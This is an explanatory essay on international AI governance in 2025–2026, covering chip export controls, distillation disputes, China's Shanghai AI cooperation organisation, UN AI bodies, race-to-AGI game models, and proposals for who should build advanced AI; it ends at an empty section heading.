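- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips freely, most countries faced limits, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none.
- In May the Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect, saying it would have insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.
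- In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling weaker AI chips to China.
- In December Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government got 25%.
- On 19 November 2026 a rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

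The revenue shares are hard to explain on security grounds, since a chip that would help the Chinese army still helps it when the Treasury takes a quarter of the price. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips instead of helping Chinese chipmakers improve. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips, which suggests they took this argument seriously.

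The November rule deals with a real gap, because a Chinese lab that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a South-East Asian data centre and use them over the internet. But the rule also limits whom a data-centre owner in a third country may serve. Malaysia, a large exporter of AI hardware, had no part in writing the rule and would lose customers under it.

People who use free Chinese models could lose too. The *Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Moonshot publishes its models for anyone to download, so a control meant to slow China would also delay a Kenyan start-up that builds on them.

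### Is distillation theft?

A lab that lacks chips can save computing power through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange came to 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training its main model of December 2024. The copied material could still be important, because labs use good answers late in training, when a small number of them can teach a model how to reason through a problem or use a tool.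 But the small share suggests that distillation adds to a lab's own work and can't replace it.

"Theft" is a poor legal description of distillation. The original developer still has its model. American copyright law does not protect text written by a machine without a human author, so a model's answers may belong to nobody. Trade-secret law allows people to work out how a product functions by studying it. The American labs' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, but breaking a contract is not theft. The fake accounts are the weak point in the Chinese labs' position, because trade-secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way of getting information.

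American labs have faced a similar argument in court. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. By that reasoning, learning from somebody else's work can be lawful even if obtaining it was not, and one could say roughly the same about distillation. The labs can reply that a distilled model competes directly with the original, whereas a chatbot doesn't replace a novel, though many authors would dispute the claim about novels.

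The moral case against distillation is stronger than the legal one. Nozick thought patents should not bind people who make the same discovery independently, but a lab that distils is copying, so his exception doesn't cover it. The argument from incentives also applies if competitors can copy an expensive model within months. But when a lab distils an American model and publishes the result, people in poor countries get some of the benefit of American research for free. No government agreed to that transfer, though it is roughly what advocates of the global claim have asked for.

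### China's public good

President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* highlights its principles that AI should develop as a global public good under the UN and that countries should respect one another's sovereignty in using it. The first principle makes a global claim to access and benefits, while the second leaves control with each government.

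Michael Caster of the human-rights group ARTICLE 19 thinks the emphasis on sovereignty serves governments at their citizens' expense. He argues in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that in practice it means deferring to state control of information. This is a serious objection to the principle, though governments that want to censor can also use an American model to do it.

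China's best evidence that it means to share AI is the open-weight models its companies have released. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Chatham House reported in August that Kimi K3 ranked third on one index of overall performance, behind two Claude models, and cost much less to run than the leading American models. People had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models nearly a billion times, though that figure overstates the number of users because one programmer may download a model many times.

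Free models have the same funding problem as any public good. In the CEIAS collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero points out that when anyone can run a model, its developer can't charge much for it. Chinese labs have therefore made very little profit from excellent technology, and investors have noticed. If she is right, the supply of free models depends on the state, on parent companies that earn money elsewhere, or on investors who expect the labs to start charging later.

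### The organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation on AI "for the benefit of all humanity". WAICO is outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing.

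Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean, went through the agreement article by article:

- **Purpose.** The organisation deals only with civilian AI. It will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, align technical standards and encourage open-source software.
- **Decisions.** A Council of all members decides by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough, provided that two-thirds of the members attend.
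- **Money.** Members pay annual dues on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals.
- **Joining and leaving.** Any state may apply. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice.
- **Start.** The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it.

With 29 members, the organisation would need 20 to attend a meeting, and 14 votes could then carry a decision. China has one vote and no veto, but it may still have a great deal of influence because it hosts the headquarters and has more AI to offer than the other members combined. Magliveras worries that membership will grow slowly at first, since an organisation with three members could meet with only two present.

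Membership has grown since the signing. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and SESEC's list of 37 members also includes Dominica, Georgia and Tanzania. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that Chinese lawmakers ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first country to do so, and its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

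SESEC's list includes no member of the G7 or the European Union, nor does it include India, South Korea or Saudi Arabia. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference, but Thailand is not on the list. Starr notes that only four of the 29 original signatories were in the top 30 of a British ranking of AI capacity: China (2nd), Malaysia (24th), Brazil (25th) and Russia (29th).

The members want different things from the organisation. An Indonesian deputy minister described it as part of "equitable technology transfer". Russia's deputy prime minister hopes to use it to promote Russian AI abroad, which is a techno-nationalist reason for joining a body with a global purpose. Kazakhstan offered to host a regional office and is also a member of Pax Silica. Airlangga Hartarto, the Indonesian minister who signed the agreement, said the Chinese and American groups were "not necessarily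 at odds".

Magliveras describes no obligation in the agreement for members to hand over models, chips or patents. China's promises are separate and fairly small. Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to Caixin Global. If all the places went to the organisation's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. The weather system may do more good, since flood and storm warnings save lives and one country can use them without leaving less for others.

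Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks the organisation mostly groups together things China was already doing with individual countries. She expects Chinese standards to spread more through China's models and equipment than through any document the Council adopts. That seems likely, because a ministry that has built its services on a Chinese model will find it easiest to adopt the tests and file formats that come with it.

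### What China keeps at home

In early July 2026, a little over a week before the signing, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limits on foreigners' access to the country's best models. They also discussed harsher penalties for stealing AI technology, a subject both the Chinese and American governments raise when the technology is their own.

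In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff article, cites a social-media account linked to state television, which said foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would apply when a company transfers the technology itself or lets somebody run it on servers abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed a registration process that allowed them to release models openly and license them overseas.

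In June Washington stopped foreigners from using an online service. Beijing proposes to leave its online services open and control downloadable files. For most users this would be more generous. But a government can have an online service switched off later, which it can't do with files that people have already downloaded. If China began refusing to register open releases, foreigners would depend on Chinese companies as Anthropic's foreign customers depended on Anthropic.

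China restricts the movement of people as well as files. Under rules in force since 15 September 2026, officials can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export controls, or if their departure would affect the country's industrial or technological security, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). Britain tried something similar with its textile workers in the eighteenth century, but Samuel Slater left anyway. An AI researcher's knowledge is harder for one person to memorize and take abroad than the design of a spinning machine, and border officers now have much better records.

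The Thai report links the exit rules to Manus, an AI-agent start-up with Chinese founders. In 2025 Manus raised $75 million in a round led by an American investor, closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. Meta then agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). In August Manus said it would operate independently again, as CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported.

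Manus was headquartered in Singapore when Meta bought it. China based its claim to the company on where the founders came from and where they had done the early work. Ian Hogarth had expected politicians to consider reversing such sales, and China has now reversed this one.

### Control or only access?

Supporters of open-weight models often say these models give users sovereignty. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) reviewed 72 works on AI sovereignty and warned against treating possession of a technology as control over it. A model hosted in the user's own country may still depend on foreign chips, software tools and updates.

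If a health ministry downloads Kimi K3 and compresses each of its 2.8 trillion parameters to half a byte, the model still takes up 1,400 gigabytes. An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the ministry needs at least ten to load the model and more to serve many doctors at once. The chips come from an American company, and the ministry may need an American licence to get them.

Once the model is running, the ministry controls its copy. It can keep patients' records in the building, retrain the model on local languages and go on using it whatever the American or Chinese government decides. But it doesn't have the training data or the methods, and it has no claim to the next version. A model may look dated within a year, and the ministry will have access to future progress only as long as somebody keeps publishing it.

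Even an ageing copy of a free model gives a government some leverage in a negotiation, because a supplier has less to gain by threatening to cut off a customer it knows could switch. Tran uses the term "retained option value" for the practical alternatives a government still has after committing itself to a technology. The fallback has to be usable, however, and a government that has never trained its staff to run a model itself can't switch to one quickly.

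Developers can't withdraw open weights once they release them. This protects users, but it also means a model stays available even if it proves useful to criminals. Anyone with the files can train away its safeguards. Blablová cites studies which found that the safeguards of some leading Chinese models are easier to bypass than those of comparable Western ones. She thinks the Shanghai organisation could help by encouraging better testing.

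### The UN's panel, dialogue and votes

In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI. The American resolution, in March, called for safe and trustworthy AI and for helping developing countries benefit from it. The Chinese resolution, in July, concentrated on training and resources for those countries. Each country co-sponsored the other's text, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote.

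In August 2025 the Assembly agreed, again without a vote, to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve as individuals, with no more than two from any country. It summarises the evidence once a year and may not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups, first held in July 2026.

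The consensus ended when Guterres nominated 40 people to the panel. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although two of its members were American academics and its reports would not be binding. The vote shows how isolated the American position was, but it is weaker evidence of enthusiasm for the panel, because 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

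Military AI has been more divisive. In November 2025 a committee of the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. Neither the Shanghai organisation nor the Global Dialogue covers military uses.

Magliveras thinks that none of the UN's work on AI can lead to binding law, and that the Shanghai organisation may fill the gap. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) similarly found that, up to mid-2025, governments had mostly chosen commitments that no court can enforce. Companies and campaigners take part in many international discussions of AI, but governments decide the agenda and the final text.

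The UN also has very little to give. Guterres has asked for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build skills and get computing power, but governments have yet to pay for it. He told the Shanghai conference that a formal proposal would come soon. The fund would equal less than 3% of private investment in American AI in 2024, which exceeded $109 billion according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*.

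### Four worlds for middle powers

Segal doubts that middle powers can do much about their position. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters and China had 15%. He thinks countries that are behind may never catch up if the best models keep requiring enormous sums and AI begins to speed up AI research.

Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, written with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the right strategy depends on two variables. One is how fast the best models improve. The other is the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap alternatives. Together they give four possible worlds:

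| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

When AI progress is slow and cheap models are nearly as good as the best, a country has little reason to build its own. It can gain more by getting AI into its hospitals, factories and government offices before others do. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that adoption is where middle powers can compete and even lead.

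If progress is fast and the gap is small, countries urgently need to adopt AI. Every country can get very capable models, so the ones that lose out are those whose companies, schools and laws take ten years to adjust. Training and money for displaced workers would matter more than a national model.

If the gap is large but progress is slow, the best models are worth having and the owners can choose their customers. A government would then try to join the favoured group, as Keir Starmer did for Britain in June. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends, among other approaches, aligning with one of the two AI superpowers. Slow progress also gives a country time to negotiate, or to build something good enough with others.

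Fast progress and a large gap are the worst combination for countries outside the United States. Winter-Levy expects Washington to tighten restrictions on the best systems as their military uses grow. In this case, the strategy for other countries is to own something the American industry can't do without. The Netherlands has such an asset because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Most countries have nothing comparable, and a country that used its chokepoint too often would encourage customers to look for alternatives.

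The Carnegie researchers recommend looking for such leverage in nearly every case, because it is useful in most of the four worlds and most useful in the most dangerous one. That advice is sensible for South Korea or Japan, but much harder for Zambia to follow.

The size of the gap depends partly on political choices. American limits on chips and distillation widen it. Chinese open releases narrow it, though Chinese export controls could widen it again. The gap also differs between tasks. In the summer of 2026, a free model was close to the best at general office work, but the American government thought Mythos was far enough ahead in hacking to justify an emergency order. A country might therefore find that a free model is nearly as good as the best for its tax office but far behind for its cyber defences.

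### Whom people trust

In a survey of 25 countries that the Pew Research Center published in October 2025, a median of 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to do so, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in one's own country ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Americans were about evenly divided on whether they trusted their own.

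The result favours national control, but Pew asked about countries and the European Union, not the UN or any new global body. A 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, published in 2025, asked what kinds of regulation people expected. International laws had the most support, at 76%, compared with 69% for national government regulation. The two findings are compatible, since someone can want rules that apply everywhere and still trust their own government most to enforce them.

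The United States and China both offer AI to other countries on terms that require some trust, but in the typical country Pew surveyed, most people did not trust either of them to regulate it well. The survey predates the June order and the Chinese export proposals.

### Does the position follow the rank?

At first glance, China's conduct in 2026 seems to be good evidence that countries become less willing to share as they catch up. Its government promoted open models while Chinese models were well behind. Officials began discussing limits the month Kimi K3 reached third place, and proposed export controls three months later.

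Beijing may instead have been copying Washington or preparing to bargain with it, which fits the timing about as well. The meetings became public less than four weeks after the June order, and The Straits Times reported that concern about American models such as Mythos had increased China's efforts to protect its own. Open releases had also continued in October, when DeepSeek and MiniMax registered theirs.

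Earlier, in August 2020, China added the technology behind personalised recommendations to its list of controlled exports, while Trump was trying to force the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the app's American business. China trailed in AI generally but was arguably ahead in recommending videos, and it made a national claim to that particular technology. This supports the idea that a country's rank in the particular technology is what counts. But this move too was partly a response to American pressure, so the evidence is inconclusive.

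The American record is harder for the theory to explain. The United States was well ahead in AI in March 2024, when it sponsored a UN resolution on sharing the technology's benefits. It was still ahead in February 2026, but it had a different president by then, and it voted against a panel of 40 scientists.

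## Proposals for who should build the most advanced AI

The United States, China and the UN have mostly offered other countries access to existing AI. Governments and researchers disagree about who should build the much stronger systems that may come next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do, and superintelligence would go far beyond that. Proposals range from a secret American project to a laboratory that many countries would own. Many proponents fear a race in which builders skip precautions to finish first.

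### How a race discourages precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, the result is a disaster for every team.

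A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. A government that makes a strong national claim to AI probably has a high enmity towards foreign teams.

Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a number μ. If μ is large, the most capable team usually wins the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety. If μ is small, a team can overtake the others by taking a slightly bigger risk.

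Suppose n teams are competing and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. They are all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Now suppose one team considers cutting its safety level by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s on average and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, s × e. The expected gain is ε × s × e/μ.
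- Its own AI becomes more dangerous by ε, which matters only if the team wins. The expected loss is ε/n.

The teams stop adjusting when the gain equals the loss:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(n × e)

Armstrong and colleagues give this formula. Safety cannot exceed 1, so a higher result means that every team takes full precautions.

With μ = 1, two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is one half. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety. Adding teams has the same effect as raising enmity, because the level of safety depends only on the number of teams multiplied by enmity (n × e). Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 would therefore take the same precautions as two national projects with an enmity of 1. Merging a country's companies into a single project makes the race safer only if it does not raise enmity too much.

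The formula relies on the strong assumptions that the first AI settles everything, that all teams dislike each other equally, and that they choose their level of safety once, without being able to respond or negotiate. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although in practice customers may prefer a safer product. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also object that the race model does not account for the incentives behind players' investment decisions. Nobody can measure μ or e for real laboratories, so the results can help identify what makes a race more dangerous, but they can't be used to estimate the danger.

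### Knowing a rival's progress

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information made their race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, so a leader with a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.25. If it chose a higher level, the second-place team would have a reason to cut its own safety and overtake it.

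Fudenberg and Koh (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They studied two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time and respond to each other. If the firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, they find it harder to keep slowing down together, because a firm can secretly build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

Both results can be correct. In the 2013 race, teams can use information only to decide how much risk to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to check whether the other is still holding back. AI companies and governments watch and respond to each other, so the 2026 result is probably more relevant to anyone trying to negotiate a slowdown.

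### When restraint serves a country's interests

Critics of a slowdown often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Root (2026) modelled the United States and China this way in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and found that they would sabotage each other in a single round. When he added risks that threaten both countries, cooperation became possible.

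*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how large a shared risk must be for countries to pause. In its game, two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

In a simplified version with two equal countries, winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause and is then certain to finish first, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, its expected value is 0.85 − 0.15C. Neither country therefore gains by being the first to race if C is above about 2.3, that is, if a catastrophe is worse than defeat by more than about 2.3 times the difference between victory and defeat.

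If the other country is already racing, however, joining in is always the better choice in this version, because the world faces the 15% risk anyway and the second racer might win. Above 2.3, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other. Roussel and colleagues call this "Trust". In their fuller version, countries that fear catastrophe enough will both pause without needing to trust each other. They also describe a case in which the leading country pauses and the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

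Roussel and colleagues show that a race is not inevitable, but not that governments fear a catastrophe enough to stop. They accept that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited. They cite polls and expert statements as evidence that fear of losing control is growing, though voters' fears may have little effect on a defence ministry. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

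Fudenberg and Koh show that profit alone can give firms a reason for restraint. Suppose that two equally advanced firms could increase their profits by 20% a year by racing, or by 10% a year by advancing only as fast as safety research allowed. If racing brings a constant risk of a disaster that would end both businesses, their formulas imply that the slower pace is better for both once that risk exceeds about 10% a year. That is a very high risk for everyone else to live with. The firms would slow down at a lower risk if they also cared about the harm to others, but this calculation assumes they care only about their own profits.

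### Who would own, control and benefit

Four proposals for building AGI assign ownership, control and gains differently:

| | Owner | Controller | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US national project** | Probably private companies under government contract | The US government | Americans first, and others if Washington chooses |
| **US-led allied partnership** | Governments and companies of the member countries | The members, with the United States leading | The members first, with some access for others |
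| **International joint laboratory** | The member states together | A council of the member states | The members, or everyone if the laboratory publishes its results |
| **Private firms with open investment** | Shareholders anywhere in the world | Company boards, under the host government's laws | Shareholders, customers and the host country's treasury |

In the race formula, a single project run jointly by all the rivals would eliminate competition. The other arrangements leave some competition, so their safety depends on how many builders remain and how much they fear each other's success.

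### An American national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could protect AGI from Chinese spies or be trusted to control it. He expected the leading companies to join more or less voluntarily and work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and he expected the main research team to move to a secure site.

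In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. It proposed multi-year contracts for AI and data-centre companies and top defence priority for the supplies they need. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, which was a government monopoly, the programme could leave these companies owned by their shareholders and probably let them keep much of the profit.

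Aschenbrenner argued mainly for national control of superintelligence, and wanted the United States to share some of the benefits. He suggested bringing in close allies under something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, and offering peaceful uses of the technology to other countries that gave up their own projects.

Other countries might act before they saw how the United States used that control. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that adversaries might take extreme preventive action if they saw American AI as a severe enough threat, even if the threat were not technically possible. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to sabotage a project that seemed close to giving one country dominance. There is also a danger at home, since a president who controlled a superintelligence might have little to fear from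 Congress, the courts or voters.

Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable lead makes everyone safer, because a country two years ahead can spend six months on safety at the critical moment, while one two months ahead cannot. The formula for races with public information supports him, since the leader's precautions grow with its lead. But this depends on the project not frightening rivals into a greater effort that shortens the lead. Stalin began his crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and the American atomic monopoly lasted only four years.

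It also matters whether China is racing to superintelligence at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of such a race. But Roussel and colleagues mention that in 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. Wu does not speak for the Chinese government, but an American official could reasonably worry about what it might do with Alibaba's results.

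### A partnership of allies

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, in a partnership between governments and companies. They would begin with a pilot project, expand it if it worked, and then merge the remaining projects into it. Finally, they would seek agreements with adversaries. A separate international agency would inspect national regulation and help spread the benefits. Countries without approved regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

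Cost and security are the practical reasons for pooling the work. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. When he wrote, no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a foreign intelligence service. A few well-guarded sites would be easier to defend than many company data centres, but they would also be more attractive targets. Scientists from many countries would need to work in them, which could let in spies such as Klaus Fuchs, who passed secrets to the Soviet Union after reaching the American bomb laboratory through a similar partnership.

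Allies would have good reason to doubt American promises. Congress cut Britain off from atomic information in 1946, and the June 2026 order gave allies no exemption. A treaty would be harder to abandon than the secret wartime agreements, but the United States has withdrawn from treaties too.

Allies could protect themselves better by keeping some of the data centres and a full copy of each model on their own territory. In 1946, American consultants wanted to spread atomic plants among countries for a similar reason. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply machines, materials and memory chips that the project would need, which gives them some power to insist on hosting data centres and models. Countries that supply nothing the project needs would have to rely on goodwill.

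The partnership would probably do less to reassure China. It would reduce the number of teams in the race model, but China might fear a coalition of rich democracies more than a single American company. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until last, when the partnership would be strongest but the adversaries might also be most alarmed. But negotiating earlier would mean making concessions before the allies knew whether their project worked.

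### A laboratory like CERN

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for international AI research. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, nine years after some of them had fought each other in a war. Each member has one vote on its council and contributes according to its national income. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available. In 1993 CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its researchers had invented, and people everywhere benefited whether or not their governments had funded CERN.

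People use "CERN for AI" to mean quite different things. In 2025 the European Commission applied it to a plan for large European computing centres, which is closer to industrial policy. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The new China-led organisation in Shanghai promotes cooperation on AI, but its founding agreement does not set up such a laboratory.

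Any country is free to build its own particle accelerator outside CERN, so an AI laboratory on the same terms would be one more competitor. In the race formula with μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, adding a third team cuts each team's safety from 0.5 to about 0.33. To be the only builder, the laboratory would need powers like those in the Baruch plan, which failed. It would also need a lot of money. CERN costs its members a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, whereas Belfield expects the largest AI training runs to require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment by 2030.

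Secrecy is another problem. CERN can publish its results because they are not dangerous, but a laboratory that published a model capable of attacking power stations would give everyone that capability. If it kept the model secret, its council would have to decide which members could use it, and the members would continue their dispute over national control there.

Supporters could avoid many of these problems by limiting the laboratory to studying how to test AI systems and keep them under control. It would publish its findings and leave building the strongest models to others. This would cost far less, and many countries could join without trusting each other with weapons. But it would not settle who builds AGI, and some research on controlling AI also makes AI more capable.

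Politics can disrupt international cooperation even in harmless science. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine, and several hundred scientists with Russian affiliations lost their access. An AI laboratory that included both the United States and China would have to survive disputes at least as serious.

### Private firms with shares for everyone

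Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014 that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity. In a 2025 working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he suggested a less ambitious way to spread the benefits. Private companies would build AGI under the laws of their home country, and people, funds and governments anywhere could buy shares in them. This arrangement resembles what already exists and relies on familiar company law, which matters if there is too little time to negotiate a new institution, though Bostrom does not argue that it is ideal.

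Foreign investors already own parts of the leading American AI companies. SoftBank of Japan and an Abu Dhabi fund have invested in OpenAI, and the sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. A country whose pension funds own shares in an American AI company loses less if that company wins, so wider foreign ownership should reduce hostility.

The obvious difficulty is the price. When Anthropic was worth $900 billion, a 1% stake would have cost $9 billion, more than most African governments collect in taxes in a year. The market price also already reflects the profits investors expect, so a buyer does especially well only if the company exceeds expectations. The shares are more like insurance. A country that fears losing its call-centre jobs to AI could make up some of the loss by owning shares in the companies that replace them.

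Poor countries would receive a transfer of wealth only if somebody gave them shares or sold them shares at a discount. A company could do this without giving up control, though its other shareholders would bear the cost.

Foreign shareholders would also have little say. Founders and special trusts often keep the important votes, and the American government can block foreign purchases on national security grounds. The June 2026 order let Anthropic's foreign investors keep their shares but took away foreigners' access to the company's two newest models. In a serious conflict, foreign investors could lose their shares too, as German owners lost their American chemical patents after 1917.

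Defenders can say that every proposal depends on the host government keeping its word. Confiscating shares would frighten off all of a government's foreign investors, so it has a reason to hesitate that it would not have with a national project. This argument is more persuasive to Japan or Norway than to China, whose leaders probably worry less about losing dividends than about American military power.

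### The windfall clause

A company can also share its gains without sharing ownership or control. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The promise is easier to ask for early, when such profits are unlikely and giving them up costs little in expectation.

The clause works like a progressive tax, with thresholds set as shares of the world's annual output, and the payments become large only if AI makes one company richer than any in history. In one example, a company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with annual profits of $200 billion would owe $1 billion, or about 12 cents for each person on Earth. A company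 that earned $2 trillion would owe $209 billion, or about $26 per person.

In the race model, sharing gains could also make the race safer. If two teams have μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, and the winner must give a third of its gains to the loser, the loser ends up with half as much as the winner. This has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5, and both teams take full precautions. The windfall clause would do much less, because it pays humanity rather than the losing side. China has about 17% of the world's people, so if every person got an equal share, even the top rate of 50% would send less than a tenth of an American company's profits there. No payment would help much if China mainly feared American weapons.

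Companies may also break or avoid the promise. They could keep their profits low by spending on expansion, or move valuable parts of the business to a firm that never signed. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025, before profits had come close to it. The non-profit instead got a stake of about 26%, which may turn out to be worth a great deal.

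A binding contract with an outside organisation would be harder for a company to escape than its own rule. A tax would be more reliable still, because it doesn't need the company's consent. But the government that collected it would answer to its own voters, who might not want to send the money abroad.

### The staff letter of July 2026

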